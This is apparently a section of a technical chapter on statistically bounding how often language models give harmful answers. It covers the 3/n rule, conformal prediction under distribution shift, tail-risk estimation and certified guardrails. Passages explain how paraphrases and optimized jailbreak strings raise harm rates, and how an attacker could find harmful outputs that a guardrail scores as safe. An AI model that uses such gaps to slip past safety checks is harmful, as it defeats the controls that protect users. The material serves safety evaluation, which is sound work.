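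AI can also help write specifications. Nikolaou and colleagues use a language model to extract requirements from a user's request, and ordinary code rejects any that mention nonexistent tools. A well-formed requirement can still misstate what the user wanted, so someone has to check it against the user's intent. Dongol avoids writing a separate disclosure policy for each task by using the reference agent's behavior as the standard. But the reference agent follows the same plan, so if the planning model misunderstood the user and included an unwanted disclosure in the plan, that disclosure counts as acceptable.

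A specification is easiest to write when software can measure the harm directly, as it can with the amount of a payment. Software can't measure bad advice this way, so engineers could instead prove that the assistant follows a substitute rule, such as never naming a particular investment. An assistant that follows this rule could still persuade a user to sell their house.

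## Measuring failure rates where no proof exists

Nobody can prove that an assistant never gives bad advice, but engineers can test it on many prompts and count the bad answers. They need a person or a program to judge whether each answer is acceptable, but they don't need access to the model's parameters.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of all prompts, and engineers test it on n independently drawn prompts. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 3/n or more, that chance is at most e⁻³, or about 5%. After n trials without a failure, the engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes three billion, or nine and a half years of testing at ten prompts a second. A single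 failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

The trials have to be independent of each other. If the 3,000 prompts are really 100 requests in 30 wordings each, and the model tends to fail on every wording of a request or on none, the test provides little more information than 100 trials, which give a bound of 3%. The prompts must also be independent of the model. If engineers retrain a model until it passes the prompts it failed, they need new prompts to measure its failure rate.

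The bound also applies only to the distribution the prompts came from. If a region of inputs makes up a fraction q of that distribution, n trials without a failure limit the failure rate inside the region to about 3/(nq). After a million such trials, the limit is about 0.3% for a topic that accounts for one prompt in 1,000. For a topic that accounts for one prompt in a million, the formula gives 3, which is no limit at all because a failure rate cannot exceed 1. In an uncovered region, q is zero or close to it, so no practical number of trials is enough.

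The 3/n rule limits how common failing prompts are, but it gives no guarantee against a user who deliberately looks for one, since that user needs only one. If the test samples uniformly from the 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts, a failure rate of one in a billion still leaves 10⁹¹ prompts that fail.

### What "probably approximately correct" means

Statisticians call guarantees of this kind "probably approximately correct" because they involve two probabilities. "Approximately" refers to the failure rate ε that the guarantee allows, and "probably" refers to the confidence 1 − β that the random sample was not misleading. In the 3/n rule, ε is 3/n and β is 5%. If many teams tested models whose true failure rate was just above 3/n, about one team in 20 would see no failures and wrongly report that the rate was at most 3/n.

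*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares three ways to obtain such guarantees. It tests them on a reachable set estimated from simulated runs of a chaotic oscillator. A failure is a new run that ends outside the estimated set.

- The holdout method takes a finished estimate, counts how many fresh samples fall outside it, and calculates a bound from the count. With no failures and β = 5%, this is the 3/n rule.
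- Conformal prediction, which can also control a detector's false alarms, starts with an error rate that the engineer has fixed in advance. It then moves the boundary of the set until enough samples lie inside.
- Scenario optimization fits the smallest set that contains the samples, sometimes after discarding a few, and bounds the error of the set it has fitted.

The researchers set β to one in a billion. This requires fewer extra samples than it might seem, because it only raises the 3 in 3/n to 20.7. The holdout method gave an average bound of 2.26% with 1,500 samples and 0.73% with 15,000. Tests without failures would have given 1.4% and 0.14%, so some samples must have fallen outside the set. More data can't lower a valid bound below the true failure rate.

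Conformal prediction gave looser bounds of 2.80% and 0.84% in this comparison. It normally requires choosing the error rate before looking at the failures, so Dietrich and colleagues had to correct for every failure count that could have occurred. All three methods assume that the samples and the future cases come independently from the same distribution, and this assumption matters more than the choice of method.

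### Correcting for a change in the inputs

If the distribution changes in a known way, engineers can sometimes reuse the old test. Suppose a model classified 1,000 road images, 900 taken by day and 100 at night, and got 9 of the day images and 10 of the night images wrong. Its test error is 1.9%. In winter, half of the images will come from the night. The correction multiplies each test image by the ratio of its new density to its old one,

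w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x),

which is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 by day and 0.5/0.1 = 5 at night. The weighted error is 5.5%. This estimate is less certain than an ordinary one from 1,000 images, because it depends heavily on the 100 night images. A common formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 360.

Now suppose winter also brings fog, which the test didn't include. The old density of foggy images is zero, so the ratio is undefined. The 1,000 images contain no information about how the model handles fog, and reweighting them can't add any.

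Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, built this correction into conformal prediction intervals. An ordinary 90% interval is wide enough to cover about 90% of the model's errors on a set of calibration examples. The corrected version gives calibration example i the weight

w(xᵢ) / (Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x)),

where x is the new input. The remaining weight goes to x itself, whose error is unknown, so the method treats that error as infinite. This has a useful consequence. If x was very rare in the old data, its own weight exceeds 10% and the interval becomes infinitely wide. With 99 calibration examples of weight 1, that happens when the ratio at x is above 11. The method then gives a vacuous answer instead of a false one.

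The researchers tested weighting on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise. Ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time when conditions stayed the same, but only 82.2% after a shift. Weighting raised this to 90.8%. The researchers had created the shift themselves, so they knew the exact ratio, and they sampled the shifted test set from the same measurements, which guaranteed overlap. The proof requires both, and the relation between inputs and outputs must also stay the same. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* calls a known shift a somewhat restricted but still practical case.

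Engineers usually have to estimate the ratio. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, avoid estimating densities and instead look for capped weights that make the old examples resemble the new inputs on average. On tests that involved predicting the properties of molecules, this cut the gap between promised and actual coverage by more than half compared with existing methods. The proven bound on that gap is much weaker. One part of it measures the remaining mismatch, and the other is

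(5 + √(½·log(1/δ))) / √(effective sample size),

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With δ = 5% and the effective sample size of 360 from the road example, this part alone is 33 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take an effective sample of about 390,000.

When old and new inputs barely overlap, Laghuvarapu and colleagues drop the new inputs that don't resemble any old example. The guarantee covers only the remaining inputs, so in practice they are again using an input envelope.

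Reweighting also fails when users choose their prompts. A user who always sends the same prompt gives it a probability of 1. If its probability under the test distribution was 10⁻²⁰, the ratio of the two is 10²⁰, and a valid confidence interval for that user's failure rate is too wide to be useful.

### Bounds for one fixed prompt

The problem of overlap does not arise for a single fixed prompt, because the only randomness is in how the model picks tokens. Engineers can therefore sample from exactly the distribution that users will face.

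*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* bounds the probability of a harmful answer in this setting. Its upper bound comes from ordinary sampling. With no harmful answers in n samples it is about 3.7/n, slightly looser than 3/n, because the method saves half of the 5% for a lower bound. The new contribution is a better lower bound:

1. Collect harmful and harmless example answers, and find the average difference between the model's internal signals for the two groups.
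2. Start from the empty answer and build a tree of partial answers. Extend the partial answer that scores highest on a combination of its probability and its resemblance to the harmful examples.
3. When the judge labels a partial answer harmful, add its probability to a running total and stop extending it. Every continuation counts as harmful too.

The true probability is at least the running total, and unlike the sampling bounds, this lower bound holds with certainty. The score in step 2 is only a guess about where to look, so a bad guess makes the bound weaker but never wrong.

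The table gives results for one dangerous request to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Each method could generate 1,000 tokens in total. Raising the temperature setting makes the choice of tokens more random.

| Temperature | Lower bound from the tree | Upper bound from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.038 |
| 0.4 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.042 |
| 0.6 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.047 |
| 0.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.049 |
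| 1.0 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.052 |

The tree search that Wadhwa and colleagues use gives upper bounds on the probability of harm, but these include all the unexplored probability. Proving a limit of one in a million therefore requires exploring all but a millionth of the total probability. At a temperature of 0.8, the search places the true probability between about one in 1.7 million and one in 20. The search can show that a model is not perfectly safe, but only the upper bound can show that harm is rare, and that bound is still subject to the arithmetic of the 3/n rule.

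The judge in this experiment was only a list of keywords. Even with a better judge, the bound would not cover a reworded request, because it applies only to the original prompt.

Rewording a request can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to trick the models they tested. For one request, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹². For the worst paraphrase of that request, it was 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times higher. At that rate, a user would get a harmful answer after about 670 attempts on average.

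A quick test can miss harmful answers even when requests keep their original wording. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its likeliest token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 requests. When 10,000 answers were sampled for each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

To estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal signals to make an unsafe version of it. They sample answers from that version and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This is the same correction as in the road example, applied to answers instead of images. It works well here because engineers can calculate both probabilities exactly and can mix the two models so that every answer the original might give remains possible. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to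 20 times fewer samples. However, the results are still estimates, and the smallest ones could be far too low if the unsafe version rarely gives the harmful answers that the original model is most likely to give.

### A certified average over prompts

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies a whole distribution of prompts. After each complete statement the model writes, a guardrail model (a classifier trained to recognize unsafe text) gives the answer so far a risk score between 0 and 1. If the risk is too high, C-SafeGen deletes the latest statement and tries again.

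The certified quantity is an upper bound on the guardrail's average score. To compute it, the engineer runs the system on a set of calibration prompts, takes the mean score, and adds a margin that depends on the number of prompts and the confidence required. If 100 prompts have a mean score of 0.05, the bound at 95% confidence is about 0.12. If all n prompts score zero, the 3/n rule gives the bound.

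The method certifies only the average risk, because the inequalities in the proof are about averages. The theorem in the paper is worded more strongly, as a guarantee that the risk of an answer stays below the bound with probability 1 − δ. If one answer in ten has a risk of 1 and the rest have a risk of 0, the bound approaches 0.1 with many calibration prompts. One answer in ten then exceeds the bound, which contradicts the theorem for δ = 5%.

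Engineers can also use the method to choose settings that keep the risk below a target. They then have to divide the 5% among all the settings they try. With 20 settings, each gets 0.25%, and the 3 in 3/n becomes 6.

The researchers tested the system with two Llama models on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two collections of harmful requests, and added strings optimized to break the models' safeguards. When the target was 0.10, the measured average risk stayed below it in every setting they reported. The system also had the lowest risk of the six methods they compared. It took about 7 seconds per answer, while generating ten answers and keeping the safest took more than 40.

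Those attacks make the test harder than one with ordinary requests, but the certificate still doesn't hold against a user who chooses prompts to cause failure, because it assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, including the same kinds of attack. Kang, Chen and Li acknowledge that new queries or new attacks could break it. An attacker could also look for harmful answers that the guardrail scores as safe, which would not raise the certified number. The certificates that Emde and colleagues give for forbidden answers are narrower, but they hold for every prompt.

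### Forecasting from small tests

Since nobody can run billions of tests before a release, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates from a few hundred prompts. The method calculates each prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behavior, and converts it to a score, −log(−log p). It assumes that at very high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. It fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to higher scores.

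If p is the probability that the worst prompt elicits the behavior, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose p is e⁻²⁰, or two in a billion, for the worst of 100 prompts, and e⁻¹⁰, or one in 22,000, for the worst of 1,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 8% for the worst of 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly miss this behavior, even though the worst of 100,000 prompts would elicit it fairly easily.

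The researchers tested the forecasts on prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly by measuring the probability of one particular sentence of instructions. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so those off by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250 and was too low 72% of the time.

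Angell and colleagues also predicted the worst case on unseen prompts from a smaller sample, with good results. However, they split their paraphrases at random, so nearly every "unseen" prompt was a new wording of a request already in the sample.

The forecasts assume that the straight line holds for prompts nobody has tried. If one prompt in a billion contains a phrase that always makes the model misbehave, you can't detect it from the ten highest scores in a test of 1,000. The forecasts also assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues note that real adversaries may adapt to the model, so the forecasts don't hold for a user who deliberately searches for failures.

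*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reaches rare events in stages instead of extrapolating. A fixed formula turns random numbers into prompts. The method keeps the worst prompts, generates variations that are at least as bad, and repeats. If it keeps the worst tenth twice, and 30% of the final group reaches the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%. With as few as 200 evaluations, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often models write extremely long answers. The estimates varied substantially with the formula that generated the prompts, and the researchers say they should not be read as rates in actual use. The estimates also don't limit what a deliberate attacker can achieve, but the search gives engineers bad prompts to study.

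Jones and colleagues suggest running their forecasts on live traffic after release. The sample then covers whatever users send, including attacks, and the forecast can change as users' behavior changes. An operator could restrict the service when the highest elicitation probabilities start to rise. But a new attack enters the sample only after someone has used it, so the warning comes too late if the first prompt works.
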